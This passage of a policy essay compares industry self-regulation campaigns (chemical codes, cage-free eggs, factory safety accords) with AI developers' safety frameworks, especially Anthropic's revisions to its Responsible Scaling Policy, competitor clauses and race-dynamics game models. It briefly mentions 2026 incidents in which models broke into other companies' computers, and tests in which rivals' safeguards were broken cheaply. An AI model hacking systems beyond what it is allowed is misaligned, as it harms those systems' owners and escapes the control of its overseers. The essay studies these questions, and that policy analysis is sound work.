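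The code's wording helps explain why. It required a company to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, and a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for failing. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also made it risky for the association to punish its members.

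A company that joined for protection could have less reason to improve. After an accident, it could point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders would find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen. The members were united by a shared reputation, which a trade association can defend by changing public opinion instead of what factories emit.

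The American nuclear power industry also regulates itself through an association, apparently with much more success. King and Lenox point to three differences. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the association could report a bad plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The association had done so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners with access to the facts.

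King and Lenox's own study seems to have served that purpose. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the research played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King and Lenox could do the research only because the law required chemical plants to publish their emissions.

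### Cage-free eggs

Animal advocates made a much more specific request, asking food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date. Most companies that made this promise did so from 2015 onwards. According to *Tactics In Practice*, a 2026 evidence review by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of about six and a half years to fulfil it.

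The main counts come from the campaigners themselves. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that The Humane League founded, publishes a yearly report and runs a tracker called Chicken Watch.

| Promises counted | Date of the count | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 or earlier | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 64% |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 6% |

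The 92% fulfillment rate for global cage-free egg commitments covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. Sarfas reported for The Humane League, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, that the rate was up from 89% the year before. Six months later it was 64%, because more than 1,000 promises had fallen due at the end of 2025. If the two counts cover roughly the same promises, only about 30% of those due in 2025 can have been listed as fulfilled by February. Some companies may have made the change without announcing it yet, so the figure will probably rise.

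Campaigners have reasons both to overstate and to understate the rate of kept promises, because a high rate impresses donors and a low one embarrasses companies that are late. They do check each claim against company reports, suppliers' statements or independent audits. A bigger weakness is that the rate counts every company equally. If small companies keep their promises more often than large ones, the 92% of companies that kept theirs could account for a much smaller share of the eggs. Kroger, a large American supermarket chain, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

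Companies have also kept their cage-free promises where it was easiest. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release that relies on the companies' own reports, names ten multinationals that promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel company IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied, but none in Greater China. Unilever reached 100% in Europe and North America, but 7% in Asia and Oceania at its last count, in 2023. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in August 2025, but by November 2026 the company had said it would end its global commitment.

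Others dropped the promise with less notice. The Humane League's list of American food manufacturers, published in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026), shows that Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood removed their policies, while Hershey, Danone and Campbell's fulfilled theirs. Public pressure sometimes works a second time. The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize abandoned its 2025 deadline, but after a campaign against the company it promised to finish by 2032, seven years later than it had first planned.

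Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* used data from 44 countries over 13 years to test whether company promises changed how farmers house hens. After allowing for cage-free laws and bird flu, the study linked each new promise to an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of a country's hens living cage-free, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, the 16 promises that Canadian companies made in 2017 would correspond to an increase of 0.56 percentage points, or nearly 147,000 hens. The researchers, who had planned the study while working for The Humane League's research arm, have only moderate confidence in the result, because something they did not measure could have increased both promises and cage-free hens.

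The share of US hens kept cage-free rose from 6% in 2015 to 46% by about 2025. Company promises don't account for the whole increase, because ten states have also banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. As evidence that campaigns produced the promises, Faunalytics cites research by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Many large companies made their promises right after a campaign against them, often in a joint press release with the campaigners, and new promises stopped when campaigning paused. This is not a controlled test, but the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

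The 6% in the table's last row is for the Better Chicken Commitment, a promise about chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better housing, less cruel slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. Its extra cost looks similar to that of cage-free eggs, at 6% to 22% of the cost of production against at least 8% to 19%. But it involves five changes instead of one, companies have been working on it for less time, and producers particularly resist the slower-growing breeds. For a restaurant that mainly sells chicken, a 10% rise in chicken prices is also much more serious than the same rise in egg prices.

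### Why some campaigns worked

In all the cases that went well, outsiders could see, or at least prove, the conduct they objected to. A pay slip from Indonesia or a photograph of a caged hen needs no explanation. Chemical emissions are invisible, but the law made companies report them. Responsible Care's management practices were much harder to observe, and a company could say it had adopted them without changing what it did.

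Low cost per unit also helped. Cage-free eggs sell for about 21 to 23 cents more per dozen in the United States, and a food company can pass some of that on to customers. The Accord capped each brand's contribution to its running costs at $500,000 a year, though repairs cost factory owners far more. The Better Chicken Commitment shows that a modest percentage increase in cost is not enough if a company has to change many things at once, or if the product is most of what it sells.

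In the Indonesian and Bangladeshi cases, the targeted companies bought their products from factories that needed their orders, so they could tell the factories to improve or lose their business. Campaigners could never have persuaded 1,600 factory owners, but they only had to persuade a few dozen brands. Hotel chains have less of this power over their hotels, and Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* describes a gap between what hotel companies promise and what their hotels buy. The animal groups it covers want companies to make cage-free eggs an enforceable standard for every hotel that carries the brand.

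The effects of outside inspection and penalties are difficult to separate, since the Accord had both and Responsible Care had neither. The most informative case is Nike, whose audits gave it plenty of information, but suppliers gained little by complying and many did not improve. Inspection seems to work much better when a bad report has consequences. Customers and campaigners can penalize companies, as arbitrators can. Most companies with early cage-free deadlines kept their promises without facing legal action, though those promises were fairly cheap to keep. Formal penalties probably matter most when breaking a promise would save a company a lot of money.

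These conclusions are based on a handful of campaigns that differ in many other ways. As with the boycotts, none of them demanded anything as expensive as delaying a company's main product.

### AI developers under the same conditions

| Condition | Factories, chemicals and eggs | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conduct | Activists could photograph a factory or a cage, and chemical plants had to report emissions | Outsiders see released models and published documents, but little of training or internal use |
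| Low cost per unit | Around 22 cents more for a dozen eggs | Low for publishing a policy, higher for thorough outside testing, very high for delaying a model |
| A buyer able to discipline suppliers | Brands could take their orders away from an unsafe factory | No brand stands above the developer. Large customers could set conditions but have few alternatives |
| Outside inspection | Engineers checked Accord factories. Members of Responsible Care graded themselves | Partial. METR has inside access at Anthropic, and other testers examine models, mostly on terms the developers accept |
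| Penalties for breach | Lost orders and arbitration under the Accord, none in practice under Responsible Care | Mainly bad publicity. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework |

AI developers come closest to the successful cases on outside inspection, though only recently. On penalties, they are more like the chemical companies of the 1990s. Under a safety framework, as under a Responsible Care code, each company sets its own limits and largely judges whether it has respected them. California's law adds fines, but caps them at $1 million per violation. The hypothetical developer that loses $150 million for each month of delay would lose $1 million in about five hours.

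How the costs compare depends on what campaigners demand. Publishing a whistleblowing policy, for example, costs a developer less than switching to cage-free eggs costs a food company. The average score of 53% on the White House commitments is harder to interpret, because that study counted what companies disclosed, while Chicken Watch counts whether they did one specific thing by a deadline. A developer could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

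A business that depends on AI could in principle do what H&M did and refuse to buy from a developer that will not admit inspectors. But H&M could choose among thousands of clothing factories, while a bank that wants one of the best models has three or four suppliers. Customers can also press a developer to loosen its standards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Where the comparison breaks down

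Nike could agree that Indonesian workers should earn more and leave its contractors to pay part of the increase. Harrison and Scorse's findings suggest that the contractors did pay, since profits and investment fell at the targeted firms. An AI developer can't pass the burden to anyone else because it trains the model itself, and campaigners want it to restrain the work its staff joined to do.

Producers do sometimes give in. In 2016, after years of pressure on drug makers from opponents of the death penalty, Pfizer restricted distribution of its products to keep American prisons from using them in executions, though this meant giving up only a negligible part of its sales. Campaigners can also monitor a producer more easily than a company that relies on suppliers. Nike had to watch hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries, and some of them deceived its auditors. Five American developers,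 working in their own offices and data centres, do most of the work that worries AI campaigners, and a small team of competent inspectors could visit all of them.

The nature of the harm makes a bigger difference. A sweatshop underpays its workers every week, so campaigners always have fresh evidence and can tell within months whether a promise has improved conditions. The worst harm that AI campaigners fear may happen once or never, and until it does, outsiders can't tell a careful developer from a reckless one that has been lucky. The Accord also dealt with rare disasters, but its engineers knew how much weight a concrete column can carry. Nobody has an equally reliable way to tell whether a new AI system will stay under human control, so even an honest inspector with full access might not know what to report.

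Both of the strongest industry responses in this section also followed a disaster. Chemical companies wrote Responsible Care after Bhopal, and only two clothing companies had signed a safety agreement for Bangladesh before Rana Plaza. Survivors in Bangladesh could at least benefit from the reforms. If people can't recover from the first major AI disaster, it will come too late to persuade anyone. Smaller incidents might prompt reforms instead, such as those of 2026 in which models broke into other companies' computers. Those incidents got far more attention than any safety report, but they visibly harmed few people.

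Partial success is also worth less in campaigns aimed at AI companies. When 64% of companies keep a cage-free promise, a great many hens live better lives regardless of what the other companies do. A repaired factory is safer even if the one next door is not. But if four frontier AI developers hold back and the fifth builds a system it can't control, the restraint of the four may have protected nobody.

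Finally, a delay has no clear maximum cost, unlike a higher wage or a cage-free egg. The food company could also take six and a half years to change its egg suppliers, and hens gained something at each step. But AI developers now release major models several times a year, so a promise with a similar deadline would apply to systems that nobody can yet describe.

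## Whether company norms survive competition

A food company can switch to cage-free eggs years before its competitors and stay in business. Many AI executives think a frontier developer can't do the same, because if it accepts a costly safety norm and its rivals don't, it will either abandon the norm or fall behind a less careful company. If they are right, a single company can't deliver the restraint that campaigners ask of it.

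### The argument from competition

The argument has three premises:

1. Safety measures cost speed, because testing, security and waiting use up staff, computing power and months.
2. Speed decides which company has the best model, and so which one wins customers and investment.
3. A company that falls behind loses its influence over how everyone else builds AI.

If all three hold, managers will either drop a costly norm that their rivals ignore or keep it while their company becomes less and less important, so that the norm protects hardly anyone. Whether they drop it depends on how they respond to pressure, but keeping it could protect hardly anyone even if the managers were entirely principled. Companies prefer to argue that keeping the norm would protect hardly anyone, because this makes dropping it look responsible.

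### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for profits of 100, and each decides whether to keep a costly safeguard. (All the numbers are invented.) If they make the same choice, they split the profits equally. If only one drops the safeguard, it gets ahead and takes 80. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and its probability is 10% if both keep the safeguard, 30% if one does and 40% if neither does. If only one developer drops the safeguard, it can therefore expect 70% of 80, or 56.

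| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A 45, B 45 | A 14, B 56 |
| A drops it | A 56, B 14 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does. It gets 56 instead of 45 if B keeps the safeguard, and 30 instead of 14 if B drops it. B is in the same position, so both drop it and each gets 30, though each would have gotten 45 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest kind of collective action problem.

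The result depends on how much a developer gains by dropping the safeguard alone. Let m be its share of the profits, which is 80 in the table. If B keeps the safeguard, A will keep it too as long as 45 > 0.7m. If B drops it, A will still keep it as long as 0.7(100 − m) > 30. Solving for m gives three cases:

- With m below about 57, both developers keep the safeguard whatever the other does.
- With m between about 57 and 64, each keeps it only if it expects the other to.
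- With m above about 64, both drop it.

A safeguard that slows developers only a little can survive without any agreement, and one that slows them somewhat more can survive if they trust each other.

Beliefs about the danger matter too. If B thinks the risk is 5% whatever anyone does, it gains nothing from an agreement to keep the safeguard, because it expects 47.5 whether both companies keep it or both drop it. B expects 76 if it alone drops the safeguard.

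In the table, A loses money by holding back alone, but doing so still cuts the risk from 40% to 30%. A company that says its restraint would help nobody is claiming that the risk would stay at 40% or rise, and facts about profits can't show whether that claim is true.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

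With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result is easy to derive. Suppose the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so winning is worth at most s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower accepts defeat if (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which means that the highest level of safety the leader can afford is:

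s = d / e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, d, divided by the enmity between the teams, e (or 1, if d is larger than e). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If the teams hardly mind who wins, the leader takes every precaution.

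Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much the teams know about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip precautions. This is awkward for campaigners who want companies to publish more. But the finding is about information on teams' capabilities, not about their precautions, and the model doesn't include regulation or lawsuits.

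*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that companies in such a trap are more likely to cooperate under four conditions. They gain more from joint restraint (raising the 45 in the table), lose less if a rival cheats (raising the 14), gain less by cheating (lowering the 56), and lose more if everyone cheats (lowering the 30). Companies also need to trust each other, which is easier if outsiders can inspect what they do. Campaigners can affect some of the numbers in the table. For example, the 56 falls if customers leave a developer that drops a safeguard.

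### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is the best available test of the argument, because the company made a costly promise on its own and later withdrew it, explaining at length why. The first version, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, each with its own safeguards. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

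A footnote ruled out the competition argument in advance. It allowed Anthropic to reclassify a model as less dangerous if, say, the world's defences against biological weapons improved, but not because rivals sold equally dangerous models, since doing so would invite a "race to the bottom".

The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

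METR, which had helped to design Anthropic's policy, had suggested a looser exception than the one Anthropic first adopted. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of such policies and joined Anthropic in 2025, quotes METR's wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). It would let a company continue if other developers posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other remedies, such as lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

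It stayed stricter only until October 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic then broadened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. After that change, an ordinary commercial rival could trigger the clause, though Anthropic would still have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

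The rest of version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still set demanding requirements. If temporary safeguards failed, Anthropic would withdraw a dangerous model from use, or delete the model if the company could not protect it from theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. But Anthropic expected that such steps "should rarely be necessary".

Anthropic loosened other terms for reasons that had little to do with rivals. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year, and that it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. That May it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security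 standards must protect against, in the same month that it first put that standard into effect. The company gave reasons for each change, some of them good. But a company that writes its own norm can adjust it to whatever it finds practical, even without competitors.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The new text separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves the most expensive safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to the industry's list and drops the general promise to pause.

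Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its public models and some it uses only internally. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals against which it grades itself.

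Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that case for theirs, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
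- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

In a close race with even one careless rival, Anthropic has promised no delay. That is the case campaigners worry about most.

Williams and Freund noticed a less obvious change in where the policy starts. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, this might make little difference. But Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, and in those cases the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old one would have kept the stronger ones.

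Anthropic softened its position slightly in April, stating that it could still pause in cases its policy does not cover. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders could not show that it had broken that promise, because they can't see what executives consider.

### Anthropic's reasons

In remarks quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had recently made similar points, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

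Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a different main reason. He thinks design flaws in the old policy were already distorting the company's work. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next danger thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have called for security that Karnofsky thinks the company could achieve only by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached a threshold, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls.

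There is some evidence for this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite for a year by then, which weakens the inference that Anthropic removed the threshold because it was about to cross it. Competition played a part under either explanation, since the staff were under pressure only because a pause would have hurt the company.

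Karnofsky's other argument concerns a "grey zone" in which a company cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model might help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

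He also denies that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". They resemble developer B when it thinks the risk is 5% whatever anyone does. If he is right about them, Anthropic could not have persuaded them by setting an example, and promising to hold back if they also held back might not have persuaded them either. He doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check his claim.

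### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, such a release would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. If Anthropic admits to high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies going ahead, it will not cause the same alarm.

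They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding new reports. They thought Anthropic had not followed its own logic, because if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for it. It could also have made some easy promises unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing a model above a certain capability.

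They point out in the company's favour that it did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also value the promise to match better safeguards. Their strongest argument compares Anthropic's three options. It could have kept its earlier promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept that promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that the extra risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

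This defence is persuasive only if Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would pause significantly because of such a policy. But while the promise stood, the threat of a pause gave managers a reason to finish safeguards early, and critics could quote the promise. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still motivate staff to meet the Roadmap's goals, and that realistic goals motivate people better than impossible ones.

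Anthropic has so far met several of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, and finished almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results itself, so this shows only that it carries out its own plans, and many campaigners wanted more than that from the policy.

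### Other companies' competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its own safeguards if rivals lack equivalent ones. Google DeepMind put one in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, and OpenAI added a more specific one to its Preparedness Framework that April.

| Policy | What rivals must do to trigger it | What the company must do before relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Bring the world close to catastrophe, as a reckless rogue state might | Consult governments and argue its case in public as far as possible |
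| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest in persuading the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, admit the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

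OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three that ordinary competition could trigger. Because the company must stay more protective than the rival it cites, two developers could not use the clause to lower each other's standards step by step. But one very careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone, because safeguards can be more protective than that developer's and still be weak. Rigorous confirmation is also difficult when companies keep their internal safeguards secret.

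Google DeepMind wrote only that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company doesn't have to show anything about a particular rival or announce that it is relying on the clause, so a critic could hardly ever prove a breach. Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because it counted a catastrophic risk only if a model would "uniquely enable" it, so the risk from a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not count.

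Anthropic broadened its clause before the other companies wrote theirs, so the idea of an exception for competition may itself have spread as a norm. But all the companies could also have taken the idea from METR's advice, which had been public since 2023.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges by July 2026, and some of them cited competitors. The institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change. Google had similarly cited competition when it dropped its weapons pledge.

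The best evidence for the competition argument is that four companies with different owners and cultures retreated from the same costly promise within a few years. This doesn't prove that competition caused each retreat, because a company that never meant to pause could use its rivals as an excuse. The difference matters to campaigners who want the promise back, because a sincere company might restore it if its rivals did the same, while an insincere one would find another reason to refuse.

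### How much safety measures cost

Some safety measures barely slow development, and these have spread. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023. Two governments had asked for such frameworks at Seoul, so imitation does not explain all of these adoptions. But companies could have refused without legal penalty, and most had little to lose by agreeing.

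A more expensive safeguard has also lasted. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block users who try to get help with biological or chemical weapons. Karnofsky says engineers had to build them into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers blocked by mistake, and get partner companies to use them too. He believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like its policy, though he isn't sure it was the best use of the effort.

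Anthropic kept these classifiers in version 3.0 and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. Google's and xAI's safeguards were much cheaper to break in FAR.AI's tests. So one company can keep a moderately costly norm for well over a year while competitors do not.

In a 2024 version of the same policy, Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees for strong security and related work. A company can commit that share of its staff and still compete, at least if it is growing quickly. Stopping a determined state from stealing a model would be much harder. Karnofsky cites research by the think tank RAND, which found the highest level of security "currently not possible".

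### Whether a delay costs a company its lead

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company wanted time to build new protections, including against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. No rival had agreed to wait. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

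That is evidence against the view that investors always punish restraint. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, so its managers could hardly have ignored the share price. But investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the new model was very powerful, and six weeks is a short delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports that the delay applies to the "general release" of new advanced models. A developer can keep training and using a model internally during such a delay, so it loses some sales but little of its research lead.

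Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required the delay. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations among its risks. So a company may hold back without having promised to, just as it may break a promise it has made. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

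Campaigners may have had some influence in this case, but the available evidence isn't enough to separate it from the government's. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's report. A company with that experience has a strong commercial reason to fix a model's hacking safeguards before release. Criticism from AI safety advocates was also growing, Nolan noted, and the MisAnthropic statement was only 12 days old.

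### Whether a slower company loses influence

Karnofsky thinks that the leader in a race is the most credible person to propose a draw, since nobody can say the leader is asking only because it is losing. This is a good reason for a careful company to want to be ahead, but only if the company does propose the draw at some point and gives up something to get it.

A reputation for safety can also help a company compete. Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, is also among the most successful developers. Its reputation attracts staff, and its app gained users when the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Rich companies can more easily afford safety teams, so success may partly explain good safety grades. Still, these examples show that following a safety norm can attract some of the staff and customers that, according to the competition argument, a company would lose.

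Those benefits depend on people noticing the norm and believing in it, so they are probably largest for a refusal that makes the news and smallest for a slow, secret improvement in security.

Some of a company's influence also depends on keeping the norm. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that they would copy its retreat too. If Anthropic keeps its lead by dropping the parts of its framework that others were copying, it keeps the influence that comes from leading but sets a weaker example.

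### Company norms that became law

Competition matters less once a law binds every competitor. According to Williams and Freund, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a separate code of practice detailing its requirements for advanced models. In 2023, Karnofsky had hoped that company practices would shape laws in this way. He thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require something companies already do, because they care a great deal about whether a practice would slow the industry down.

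A voluntary norm can therefore matter even if it would not have lasted on its own. If one company shows that a practice is affordable, lawmakers can require it of every company, including those that never cared about it. In California, the requirement covers xAI, which had not fully met the Seoul deadline.

The laws have mostly adopted the least demanding parts of the frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide what goes into it and change it later if it explains why. The EU's code nominally goes further. Companies that sign it agree not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they write the criteria for what is acceptable. Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under specified conditions.

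A law also does not necessarily protect the voluntary policy that inspired it. Anthropic now covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law, as long as the compliance document stays the same.

### Norms about disclosure and norms about stopping

The competition argument is much stronger against norms that require a company to stop than against norms that require it to disclose something. A developer that publishes a Risk Report loses some staff time and perhaps a few secrets, but the report is useful to regulators and customers even if no rival publishes one. A developer that stops training may lose its position, and if its rivals continue, the world may gain only a short delay or none. In the two-developer game, m is low for most disclosure norms and high for a pause.

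Safeguards on models already in use fall between the two. They cost money and annoy customers, but a developer can still sell the product. Anthropic's classifiers suggest that such safeguards can survive some competition, but its retreat on security against hostile states suggests a limit.

Disclosure can make stopping more likely, but only if somebody acts on what a company discloses. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must admit when its models pose significant risks, even if it thinks rivals' models are just as bad. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals would anyway, it must compare itself with them, describe what it did to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Campaigners could quote such a report to legislators as proof that a company can't keep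 the risk low by itself, which Karnofsky thinks is true.

Anthropic has also begun to treat the speed of development as a separate issue. In October 2026 it said it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Companies usually keep promises of this kind, but publishing the framework would not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

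## Promises to slow down if rivals do too

In the two-developer game, each company drops a costly safeguard because it does better that way whatever its rival does. A conditional commitment, a promise to act only if named others do the same, can change this. A company that refuses to join no longer benefits from its rivals' restraint, because they won't hold back unless it does. In September 2026 the heads of four leading American developers endorsed a slower pace for the whole industry. By early December the companies were still discussing how to measure that pace.

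### A worked example with five developers

Suppose five developers compete for profits of 100, and each decides whether to slow down. (The numbers are again invented.) A catastrophe would leave all of them with nothing, and it becomes less likely as more of them slow down. But a developer that races while others slow down takes a larger share of the profits. If four slow down, for instance, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 80%. Without a catastrophe, each of the four gets 17 and the racer gets 32, so their expected profits are 13.6 and 25.6.

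| Developers slowing down | Chance of catastrophe | Expected profit of each that slows | Expected profit of each that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | 12 |
| 1 | 38% | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 36% | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 30% | 9.8 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 20% | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 10% | 18 | – |

Without any promises, all five developers race. A developer expects 25.6 by racing instead of 18 by slowing down if the other four slow down, and 12 instead of 7.4 if none of them does. Racing also gives the higher expected value if one, two or three of them slow down, so each developer ends up with 12.

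Each developer could instead promise to slow down only if all five make the same promise. Signing is safe, because if anyone refuses, nobody slows down and the signatory still gets 12. If the other four have signed, the fifth developer raises its own expected profit from 12 to 18 by signing. It can't get 25.6 by refusing, since the others would then race too.

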